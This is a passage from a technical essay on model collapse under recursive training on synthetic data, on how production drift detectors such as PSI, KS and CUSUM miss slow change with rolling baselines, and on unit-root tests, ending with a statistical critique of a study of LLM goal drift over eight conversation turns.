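Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the earlier experiments mostly threw away old data, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. In each round they generated a new dataset of the same size and either replaced the previous data with it or added it to everything so far. Error on held-out original stories rose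 when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell for every model size they tried when they let the data accumulate.

They explain the difference with linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. Each round of generated data adds fresh noise. With replacement, all of that noise enters the next model. With accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set, so their contribution to the squared error is 1/i² as large, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. They also consider an intermediate case, in which the generated data replace the old data but the dataset grows in every round. Relative to the first model's error, the results are:

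| Training data in round n | Error after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest generated data, fixed size | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Newest generated data, n times as much | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The values in the middle row grow logarithmically, so they have no upper limit, but over any few late rounds they would be hard to distinguish from those in the bottom row.

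Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose slowly, and the generated faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

### Bounded error and convergence to the truth

Keeping the original data limits the error but doesn't remove it. If each round of the Gaussian example added its samples to the earlier ones instead of replacing them, the mean would end up with a typical error of about 0.13, close to the 0.1 it had after the first round. The error wouldn't return to zero, because no new information about the true mean would enter the loop.

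Adding fresh real data in each round pulls the model back towards the truth. Suppose each round discards its old data and trains on 10 real samples and 90 generated ones. On average, the mean then moves a tenth of the way back to the truth each round. Instead of freezing, it fluctuates around the truth with a standard deviation of about 0.23, the noise floor. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves a similar result for distributions over categories, such as possible next tokens. If the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold, training converges to within some distance of a stable point.

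Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, combine the two remedies. In their Gaussian loop, data accumulate and each new batch contains some real samples, but nobody knows which ones they are. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true one for any fixed share of real data above zero. The share may even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With equal-sized batches, a share that falls like 1/ln t, where t is the round number, is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not.

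However, convergence can be extremely slow. To halve the squared error, the loop needs about 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is. In simulations, the error first rose by 25% with 90% synthetic data and by 62% with 99%. In the 99% case, it then fell so slowly that it was still far from zero after 100,000 rounds. A flat chart can therefore also come from a loop that is converging to the truth, but too slowly to be useful.

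They also trained an image model on mixtures of real and generated pictures. Quality improved in the first round whenever some of the new pictures were real, but when a large share was synthetic, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that the simple model and training method may be the cause.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that it generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks to zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the claim that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. But Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic loss of performance under realistic conditions, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better.

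Much of this disagreement is over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the 28 papers they examined. Under some, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone counts as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. A loop that levels off 20% above its original error has collapsed under the first kind of definition but not the second. In the terms used here, it is bounded but has not converged to the reference behaviour.

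The papers also assume different kinds of synthetic data, so both results can be correct. *Strong Model Collapse* considers data from any distribution that differs from the real one. If that difference is fixed, collecting more of the same mixture can't remove it. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the synthetic data come from a model that is improving, so the difference shrinks.

The type of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied a single round of training at a larger scale. Mixing natural text with synthetic rephrasings of web text caused no degradation at foreseeable scales, but textbook-style synthetic text often did, even when mixed with a large share of natural text. By contrast, an earlier study that it discusses had found collapse in a 124-million-parameter model with as little as 1% synthetic data.

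The evidence against catastrophic collapse looks strong. Leading models have kept improving while the amount of generated text online has grown, and the worst results come from loops that discard their real data. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that in a simple model, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data, so with today's datasets it would take trillions of rounds. The loss of rare cases is harder to dismiss. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of it, though they don't know how much or how fast. Rare material can start to disappear in the first round, because a fact expected to appear once in a dataset has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, and in a loop without real data it can't return once it is gone.

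### Signals that expose the problem

In a retraining loop, the most convenient test data are often the newest, which the model's predecessor may have generated. The Gaussian example shows how misleading it can be to test on such data. The table below gives the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to each value) for a run whose variance follows the median path. The mean stays at its original value to isolate the effect of the lost variance.

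| Round | Loss on the model's own samples | Loss on held-out real data | Samples more than 2 original standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 4.6% |
| 50 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.79 | 0.09% |
| 500 | −1.11 | 76 | effectively 0% |

When the model is scored on its own output, it appears to improve steadily because that output becomes easier to predict, but it gets worse on held-out real data. The extra loss on real data is the KL divergence of the fitted distribution from the true one, which grows without limit even though the Wasserstein distance between them levels off.

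Coverage of rare cases gives an earlier warning than the loss on real data. By round 50, the loss has risen by only 5%, but the share of extreme values has fallen by more than three quarters. The loss rises slowly because it is an average, and rare cases contribute little to it.

The same can happen with skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and examined its performance on maths problems by skill. The results suggest that synthetic data can strengthen skills the model already has while weakening those it has barely learned. Overall accuracy is too coarse to show this, just as the 90% average in the earlier example hid the decline in languages other than English.

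Suppose the company with the customer-service model regularly fine-tuned it on its own resolved conversations. To detect collapse, the company could set aside several hundred real questions with answers written by staff, and never train on them. It could also list rare types of request, such as a refund after a customer's death, and test each one separately in every round, because a random sample of 200 conversations has about an 82% chance of missing a type that makes up one in 1,000.

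## How production drift detectors work, and how slow change gets past them

A drift detector is a program that compares a system's recent data with a baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Installing one requires choosing a quantity to watch, a baseline, a measure of difference and a threshold. A poor choice of any of these can let a change go undetected, but slow change goes undetected mostly because of the baseline.

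### Inputs, predictions and accuracy

A team can monitor a model's inputs, its predictions, or its accuracy. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, use "data drift" for a shift in the inputs and "label drift" for a shift in the predictions. Teams use these two shifts as proxies for accuracy because the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers.

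The proxies can raise false alarms and miss real faults. Suppose the company with the customer-service model launches a product, and the share of questions about delivery rises from 10% to 30%. The inputs and answers have both changed a lot, but the model may handle delivery questions as well as any others. In the earlier refund example, the questions and answers stayed the same while the correct answer changed, so only comparing the model's answers with the correct ones would reveal the fault.

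That comparison has to wait for the true labels. *What Changed?* (2026) measured the effect of this wait with a detector that normally took 1,300 samples to detect a loss of accuracy. When the labels arrived 1,000 samples late, detection took 2,300 samples, and when they arrived 2,000 samples late, it took 3,300. The wait did not affect detection of input drift, which needs no labels. Similarly, a bank that learns after a year whether a loan has defaulted would add a year to its detection time. The customer-service company can avoid most of the wait by paying staff to grade a sample of answers each week.

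*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, more than half from outside the academic literature. The sources most often covered operational performance (such as response times and error rates), input drift, safety and prediction drift. Many also covered accuracy, but only two covered concept drift. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation of it and only nine had tested it in live production.

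*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. Teams in six of the groups monitored their models' predictions, mostly for changes in distribution. Teams in three groups tracked accuracy when feedback was available. One practitioner recalled that a faulty filter had excluded a quarter of the team's data for what seemed to be a few months before anyone noticed.

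### Two measures of difference

The Population Stability Index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the baseline share:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)·ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the recent share in bin i and qᵢ the baseline share. This is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. According to a rule of thumb in *Metric Hub* (2026), a PSI below 0.1 means a very slight change and one above 0.2 a significant change. Other sources put the upper limit at 0.25.

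The PSI does not change when values move within a bin, and it does not depend on how far values move between bins. If a baseline has ten bins with equal numbers of values and half the values in one bin move to another, the PSI is 0.055 whether they move to the next bin or to the far end of the scale.

The population stability index (PSI) also shrinks small changes. For a normally distributed quantity whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the PSI is about δ², so a threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations. If a team compares each month with the last and the mean shifts by 0.3 standard deviations a month, the PSI is about 0.09 every time, which counts as a very slight change. After a year, though, the mean has shifted by 3.6 standard deviations.

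The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. Its statistic is

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of recent values at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for the baseline. With a baseline much larger than the recent batch of n values, D exceeds about 1.36/√n in 5% of batches when nothing has changed, so teams often use that as the threshold.

The KS test is poor at detecting changes that affect only a small share of values. If 1% of a model's predictions become absurd and the rest stay the same, D rises by at most about 0.01, and a batch would need about 18,500 values for a difference that small to reach the threshold.

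Teams usually apply both measures to one variable at a time, which hides changes in how variables combine. Suppose half of all questions come from new customers, half are about refunds, and at first the two are unrelated. Later, every refund question comes from a new customer. Both shares are still half, so neither measure detects the change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tests the joint distribution of several variables in e-commerce data to catch such changes.

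### Thresholds and false alarms

Random variation makes the PSI positive even when nothing has changed. According to a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo that *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) relies on, the quantity PSI·nm/(n + m) then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. Here n and m are the sizes of the two samples and r is the number of bins. For ten bins and a very large baseline, this gives:

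| Recent batch | Average PSI with no drift | Level that the PSI exceeds 5% of the time with no drift |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.00009 | 0.00017 |

A threshold of 0.2 therefore produces frequent false alarms with batches of 50, while with batches of 100,000 it misses changes far too large to be chance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) criticises the 0.25 rule for the same reason. A fixed threshold can still make sense if a team has decided how large a change matters, because a tiny change can be statistically certain and have no practical effect. The team then needs batches large enough to measure a change of that size.

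In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms under continuous monitoring, using Adult Income, a standard dataset with 14 variables. On each of 30 simulated days, five detectors compared a random batch with a fixed baseline from the same distribution, so every alarm was false. Two of the detectors were PSI, with a threshold of 0.2, and the KS test. Two others, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) and LSDD (least-squares density difference), compare all the variables at once. The fifth, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell recent data from the baseline and raises an alarm if it succeeds. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm over five repetitions.

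| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The PSI gave even more false alarms than the chi-squared formula predicts. For batches of 100, the formula predicts about seven days with a false alarm on at least one of 14 independent variables, but Singh found 29. Sparse bins are a likely reason. If a category makes up 2% of the baseline and is missing from today's batch, software often replaces the zero with a small number such as 0.0001 so that the logarithm is defined. That bin alone then adds 0.11 to the PSI. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) also warns that one sparse bin can dominate the index, and compares the PSI with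 the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2 but is less sensitive to shifts.

The low numbers for KS, LSDD and MMD need some caution because the tests were apparently stricter than their stated settings. Singh set all three to a false-alarm rate of 5%, which should give false alarms on about 1.5 days in 30, but none averaged more than 0.6. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, substantially reduced false alarms. The tables show identical results with and without the correction, so the study provides no evidence for that claim.

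Singh then shifted one variable, age, gradually over ten days:

| Detector | Days with an alarm, 5-year shift | Average time to first alarm | Days with an alarm, 20-year shift | Average time to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% | 7.4 days | 90% | 2.0 days |
| PSI | 40% | 5.2 days | 84% | 2.6 days |
| LSDD | 8% | 7.0 days | 74% | 3.6 days |
| Adversarial validation | 0% | none | 46% | 6.4 days |
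| MMD | 0% | none | 0% | none |

MMD's very low false-alarm rate is of little use here because it also missed every real shift. The other detectors were slower and less reliable when the shift was smaller. Even the 5-year shift was complete in ten days, which is fast compared with slow drift, and the fixed baseline gave every detector its best chance of catching it. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) found a larger gap in simulations of a wireless network, where its detector caught a sudden step in interference within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to catch a gradual ramp.

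### How a rolling baseline absorbs a trend

A rolling baseline moves forward with time, so it drifts along with the score it is compared against. Suppose a score falls by δ a day. Once the decline has lasted 30 days, the mean of the last 7 days is 3δ above today's score, and the mean of the last 30 days is 14.5δ above it. The gap between the two means is 11.5δ, and it stays the same for as long as the decline continues at this rate.

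When a score falls steadily, the gap between two moving windows equals the daily loss multiplied by the number of days between the windows' midpoints. If the midpoints are L days apart and the alarm threshold is c, the check never raises an alarm for a steady loss slower than c/L per day, however far the score falls in total. Once the decline stops, the gap shrinks to zero and the lower score becomes the new baseline.

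Adjusting the window length changes this limit but doesn't remove it. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid changes. Some detectors, such as ADWIN, adjust the length automatically and keep old data until they detect drift.

*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a rolling check for gradual drift that the retailer Target runs on its product recommendations. Every four hours, a language model scores how well pairs of products go together, on a scale from 1 to 10. For each recommendation strategy, such as suggesting substitutes or bundles, the check compares the 7-day mean with the 30-day mean. It issues a warning if the 7-day mean score is at least 1.0 point lower, or if the alert rate, the share of pairs scoring 3 or less, is at least 10 percentage points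 higher.

For a steady loss of 0.08 points a day, the score comparison gives:

| Days since the decline began | Total loss | 30-day mean minus 7-day mean | Fixed baseline minus 7-day mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 1.20 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 2.40 | 0.92 | 2.12 |
| 60 | 4.80 | 0.92 | 4.52 |

The rolling gap stops at 0.92 and never reaches the 1.0-point threshold. The same threshold would trigger a warning on day 16 if the comparison used a fixed baseline.

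The last row is an extreme case because scores cannot go below 1. In one production run the mean score was 5.54, and substitutes, with a mean of 6.54, was the only one of the three main strategies whose score could fall by 4.8 points. The alert rate would also probably trigger a warning well before the score fell that far. In that run, alert rates were about 15 percentage points higher for each point by which a strategy's mean score was lower. A separate comparison of old and new bundle algorithms gives about 14. At these rates, a score gap of 0.92 would come with an alert-rate gap of 13 or 14 percentage points, above the threshold of 10.

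Both parts of the check would probably miss a loss of 0.05 points a day. The score gap would settle at 0.58 and the alert-rate gap at 8 or 9 percentage points, while the mean fell by three points in 60 days. This estimate assumes that score and alert rate are related in a declining strategy as they are in the comparisons above. If the decline mostly affected good recommendations, lowering their scores from 9 to 6, for example, the alert rate would hardly change and the check could miss a faster loss.

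MOSS's other safeguards would not reliably catch such a decline either. A check for sudden change compares the current run with the 7-day mean, but the difference would be only about 0.2 points, and the threshold is 1.5. Nesen and colleagues also recommend periodically re-scoring a fixed set of product pairs. This would show whether the language model had become a stricter or more lenient judge, but not whether the recommendations had become worse, because the pairs stay the same.

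The most useful fixed check is the rule that sends staff an alert to review for every pair scoring 3 or less. A long decline would usually fill that review queue, so someone might notice, but the drift checks include no fixed limit on its length. The 11.5-day figure also assumes runs of similar size, because MOSS gives more weight to runs that score more pairs. Nesen and colleagues describe their thresholds as initial heuristics and have not yet measured the detection delay or the false alarm rate.

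### Adding up deviations from a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline works best with a method that accumulates small deviations. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. Let z(t) be the day's deviation from the baseline mean, counted as positive in the harmful direction and measured in standard deviations. The sum starts at zero and follows

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k),

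with an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. The number k is the allowance. While the average deviation is below k, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and once it is above k the sum tends to grow. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides, k should be half the size of the shift one wants to detect, and a common default is 0.5.

With an allowance of k = 0.5, a threshold of h = 5 and a trend of 0.01 standard deviations a day, the average deviation stays within the allowance for the first 50 days. Without noise, the sum grows by 0.01 on day 51, 0.02 on day 52 and so on, and reaches the threshold on day 82. With noise, more than half of runs would raise an alarm by then, because a few high readings in a row can push the sum over the threshold early.

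With the same trend, the gap between the 7-day and 30-day means settles at 0.115 standard deviations. Independent daily noise makes that gap vary with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so no threshold on the gap could reliably distinguish the trend from chance.

CUSUM's advantage over simpler fixed-baseline methods is smaller. A Shewhart chart, which tests each reading separately, would raise an alarm within about 94 days in half of runs with a limit of three standard deviations. It would also produce slightly more false alarms than the CUSUM above.

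The resolution rate in the first section fell by 0.1 percentage points a week, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Again ignoring noise, a CUSUM with the default settings reaches its threshold in week 20, when the rate has fallen by two points. For MOSS, if daily mean scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a CUSUM would catch the loss of 0.05 points a day in about eight days. But a CUSUM can't detect worsening behaviour if the metric it tracks stays flat.

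The method also depends on a good estimate of the baseline. The mean of four weekly readings has a standard error of 0.5 standard deviations, as large as the default allowance. If the estimate is too high by that much, the average time to a false alarm drops from 938 weeks to about 38. If it is too low, the method takes longer to detect a real decline. With 25 weekly readings, the standard error falls to 0.2 standard deviations.

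### The trade between false alarms and delay

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed readings, with an allowance of 0.5, gives:

| Threshold h | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a sudden shift of 1 standard deviation | Day on which a trend of 0.01 a day reaches the threshold, ignoring noise |
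|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 | 74 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 | 78 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 | 82 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 16 | 90 |

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows much more slowly. A team watching 100 independent metrics with a threshold of 5 would get a false alarm about every nine days. Raising the threshold to 8 would cut false alarms to about two a year and delay detection of the slow trend by only eight more days.

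The tradeoff between fast detection and few false alarms is worse for small shifts. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates CUSUM with a sudden shift of 0.1 standard deviations, too small to see on a chart. The alarm came 60 samples after the shift, but by the approximation used above, the average delay at that threshold is about 250 samples, with a false alarm every 1,000 or so. A lower threshold would have caught this shift sooner but would also have produced a false alarm long before it. On average, halving the threshold reduces the delay to about 90 samples but brings a false alarm every 190.

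Xie and colleagues also set out the theorems that make CUSUM attractive. When false alarms are rare, the smallest achievable average delay is approximately

ln(γ)/D,

where γ is the average time to a false alarm and D is the KL divergence of the distribution after the change from the one before it. For a shift of δ standard deviations in a normal distribution, D is δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. CUSUM attains this limit. A slightly modified version is exactly optimal by one standard criterion, because no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

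These results assume that the readings are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another after it, and that the switch happens all at once. A slow trend violates the last two assumptions because the distribution is different every day. Ram and Ramdas (2026) call the assumption of known distributions "extremely oversimplified" in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*. They extend the limit on delay to distributions known only to belong to broad families. For bounded quantities, they construct a detector that attains the limit when the mean moves above a stated level. Their theory still assumes a single switch, after which the distribution stays the same.

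An allowance smaller than the default can detect a trend sooner. With k = 0.25, and h raised to 8.5 to keep the false-alarm rate about the same, the trend of 0.01 a day reaches the threshold on day 66 instead of day 82, but a sudden shift of one standard deviation takes 12 days to detect instead of 10. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* examines trend detection directly. It notes that earlier literature recommended CUSUM and the exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent readings more weight, and compares them with other methods, including one built for linear trends.

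### Why teams use rolling baselines, and how to keep both kinds

A detector with a fixed baseline flags every lasting change as a fault. Questions about late parcels rise every December, so a detector with a baseline from June would raise an alarm each winter, and staff would learn to ignore it. A new product or a deliberate policy change could set off the alarm permanently. A rolling baseline adapts to such changes within weeks and catches sudden faults well.

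Practitioners find it hard to tell harmless changes from faults. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, nine sources reported difficulty separating real drift from seasonal variation, noise and similar effects, and 15 reported problems with thresholds and the quality of alerts. Practitioners who spoke to Leest and colleagues said extensive monitoring produced many false positives. One team reduced them by treating a shift as important only when several signals moved together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. That rule works for broken data feeds, but it would filter out a slow decline that appeared in only one signal.

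Using both a fixed and a moving baseline is a better solution. *Q-TRACE* (2026) does this to detect attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys using light. The equipment drifts slowly even without an attack, which makes comparisons with the original calibration less sensitive. The system therefore also compares each recent block of data with the 48 measurement windows just before it. The moving comparison can miss an attack that builds up slowly enough, but the fixed one eventually catches it.

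An alarm from the rolling baseline suggests that something has just broken, so engineers can look for a recent change in the software or data. An alarm from the fixed baseline means that the system has changed since somebody approved it, and a person has to decide whether the change was legitimate.

Comparing a metric with the same period last year accounts for regular seasonal changes and still limits slow drift. This is a rolling baseline with a 365-day lag, so a threshold of 1.0 point misses a steady loss only if the loss is slower than one point a year. However, a new system has no data from the previous year, and a loss just below that limit could go undetected for many years.

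Fixed baselines also tend to become rolling ones when routine approvals reset them. Suppose a company reviews its customer-service model every quarter, accepts any fall in accuracy of less than two points, and then adopts the latest quarter as the new baseline. Accuracy could fall by 1.9 points a quarter, or 7.6 points in a year, and pass every review. To prevent this, the company could record the reason for each approved change and keep the original baseline alongside the new one. Reviewers would then see the total change since the first approved version each time.

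## Telling a return to normal from slow drift in a short record

A comparison with a fixed baseline can show that a metric has moved, but not whether it will come back. The simplest model for studying that question is

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + noise,

where x is the metric's distance from its long-run mean, and the noise is a fresh random amount at each step with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the series is mean-reverting, because each step removes a fraction 1 − φ of any displacement on average. The noisy conversation example in the first section had φ = 0.8. At φ = 1 the series is a random walk. Nothing pulls it back, and the effect of every disturbance is permanent.

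### What low variance leaves open

When φ is below 1, the variance V settles at σ²/(1 − φ²), the solution of V = φ²V + σ².

| φ | Steps until half a displacement remains | Long-run standard deviation when σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2.29 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 5.03 |
| 1 | never | grows without limit |

A low variance can therefore come from a strong restoring force or from small disturbances. Suppose one system has φ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and another has φ = 0.98 and σ = 0.23. Both have a long-run standard deviation of about 1.15. If a large disturbance pushes both to 10, then ten steps later the first is back at 0.01, while the second is still at 8.2.

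Telling φ = 0.98 from φ = 1 takes a long record. Sixty weekly readings cover less than two half-lives at φ = 0.98. If a series starts at its mean, after 60 weeks it will typically be 4.8σ away if φ is 0.98 and 7.7σ away if it is a random walk. A single record provides only one such distance, and 5σ would be unremarkable in either case.

Estimating φ from the whole record doesn't solve the problem. The estimate from T readings has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/T), a standard formula that Wagner (2015) sets out in *Unit Root Tests voor AR(1) Processen*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft. For φ = 0.98 and 60 readings, the standard error is 0.026, larger than the gap of 0.02 that the operator wants to detect.

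### Unit-root tests and their reverse

Economists have the same difficulty with series such as unemployment. A recession's effect on the unemployment rate fades if the rate reverts to a natural level, but is permanent if the rate follows a random walk. Economists use unit-root tests to distinguish the two cases. The name comes from the equation 1 − φz = 0, which has 1 as a root when φ = 1.

The Dickey–Fuller test is the best known test for this. It regresses each change in the series on the level just before it. The slope estimates φ − 1, and the test divides it by its standard error. The test assumes that the series is a random walk and rejects this if the ratio is negative enough. The ratio does not follow the usual bell curve when φ = 1, so the threshold has to come from theory or simulation. Wagner simulated 50,000 random walks and found that, with 50 readings, the ratio fell below −1.97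 in 5% of them.

A test's power is the probability that it rejects the starting assumption when that assumption is false. Wagner estimated it for series that do return to a known mean of zero:

| True φ | 25 readings | 50 readings | 100 readings | 250 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 32% | 75% | 100% |

With 50 readings and φ = 0.9, the test misses the return to the mean about two times in three.

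Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996), in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, explain the pattern in this table. In large samples, power depends on T and φ only through the product c = T(φ − 1). For example, 25 readings at φ = 0.8 and 50 readings at φ = 0.9 both give c = −5 and power of about a third. For 60 readings at φ = 0.98, c is −1.2 and power is between 5% and 15%. Reaching 75% power at that φ requires c to be about −10, which means 500 readings, or almost ten years at one a week.

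A better test would not help much. Elliott and colleagues derive an upper limit on the power of any unit-root test for normally distributed data, and the Dickey–Fuller test comes close to that limit when the mean is known. The mean is usually unknown, and the standard test then does worse, but their modified version recovers much of the lost power.

Sampling more often doesn't help much either. If the operator replaces 60 weekly readings with 420 daily ones, φ per step rises from 0.98 to about 0.997, and c stays at −1.2. More frequent readings can average out measurement error, but the record still covers the same number of half-lives.

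Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt, in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, drew attention to what this means for interpreting the tests. A unit-root test keeps the random walk unless there is strong evidence against it, so economists' frequent failure to reject it may only show that their series contain little information. Their own test, known as KPSS after its authors, starts from the opposite assumption. It treats the series as a fixed mean or trend plus stationary noise plus a random walk, and assumes at first that the steps of the random walk have zero variance. The statistic is

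KPSS = (1/T²)·Σ S(t)²/σ̂²,

where S(t) is the running sum of deviations from the fitted mean or trend, and σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance that allows for correlation between neighbouring readings. A series that spends long stretches on one side of its mean builds up large running sums, and the test then rejects stationarity.

Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, found in simulations that using KPSS together with a standard unit-root test may reduce wrong conclusions. If only the unit-root test rejects, the record supports a return to the mean. If only KPSS rejects, the record supports a random walk. If neither rejects, which is common with short records, the result is inconclusive. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) warns that the KPSS result depends heavily on how the analyst estimates σ̂², and that the test rejects stationarity too often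 when φ is close to 1. A series with φ = 0.98 may therefore fail KPSS even though it tends to return to its mean.

A KPSS test starts by assuming stationarity, so a short, uninformative record will tend to pass it. "We found no evidence against stationarity" is therefore a weak claim unless the operator also reports the test's power. Rejecting a random walk is stronger evidence that a system is stable. The underlying problem, however, is the lack of data rather than a flaw in one kind of test. Gonzalo and Lee (1995), in *No Lack of Relative Power of the Dickey-Fuller Tests for Unit Roots*, show numerically that ordinary t-tests on stationary series have similarly low power.

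Even a long record that clearly rules out a random walk does not prove that the series will stay near its mean. Suppose a metric is ln t plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that it grows without limit. Over 1,000 steps, ln t varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 1, so the estimate of φ is near 0.5 and a Dickey–Fuller test with a fitted mean firmly rejects a random walk. In a record this long, KPSS would also reject stationarity, because most early readings lie below the average and most later ones above it. When both tests reject, the analyst should suspect a moving mean.

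### Eight turns of conversation

Dongre and colleagues regressed the change in KL divergence from GPT-4.1 on the current level of that divergence, and took a negative slope as a sign of a restoring force. Their regression has the same form as the Dickey–Fuller test, so the same cautions apply.

The researchers tested three open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B, on two kinds of task. In the synthetic task, the model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. The other task used τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, with the tested models playing the customer. In some runs, the researchers restated the goal at two of the turns.

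For the regression, they fitted

change in KL divergence = a + b·(current KL divergence),

and estimated the equilibrium as −a/b. In the notation used here, φ = 1 + b.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Implied φ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | no | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
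| LLaMA-3.1-8B | no | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

The paper reports a consistent downward shift with reminders, but the estimate for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose. The smaller LLaMA model's fall from 20.4 to 17.6 also comes from a fit that describes an unstable system. With φ = −1.44, a displacement of 1 becomes −1.44 at the next turn, then 2.1, then −3.0, and about −13 after seven turns. A negative slope (φ − 1) indicates stability only if it is also greater than −2.

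A short random walk also usually produces a negative slope. Wagner's formula for long random walks gives a negative slope in 68% of cases when the mean is known to be zero. When the regression must estimate the mean as well, as this one does, the share rises to 96% for long walks and is still more than 92% for walks of only eight readings. The fitted mean lies in the middle of whatever path the walk took, so readings above it tend to come before lower ones.

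Each regression seems to have used only eight readings. The paper also gives a rank correlation between level and change for each regression, and all six values, such as −0.321 and −0.893, are ones that seven pairs can produce, which is the number of pairs in a single eight-turn series. Dongre and colleagues say they computed confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations, so each series may be an average over many of them. Averaging reduces noise, but like the 90% average in the earlier example, it can hide drift if some conversations move away from the goal while others move towards it.

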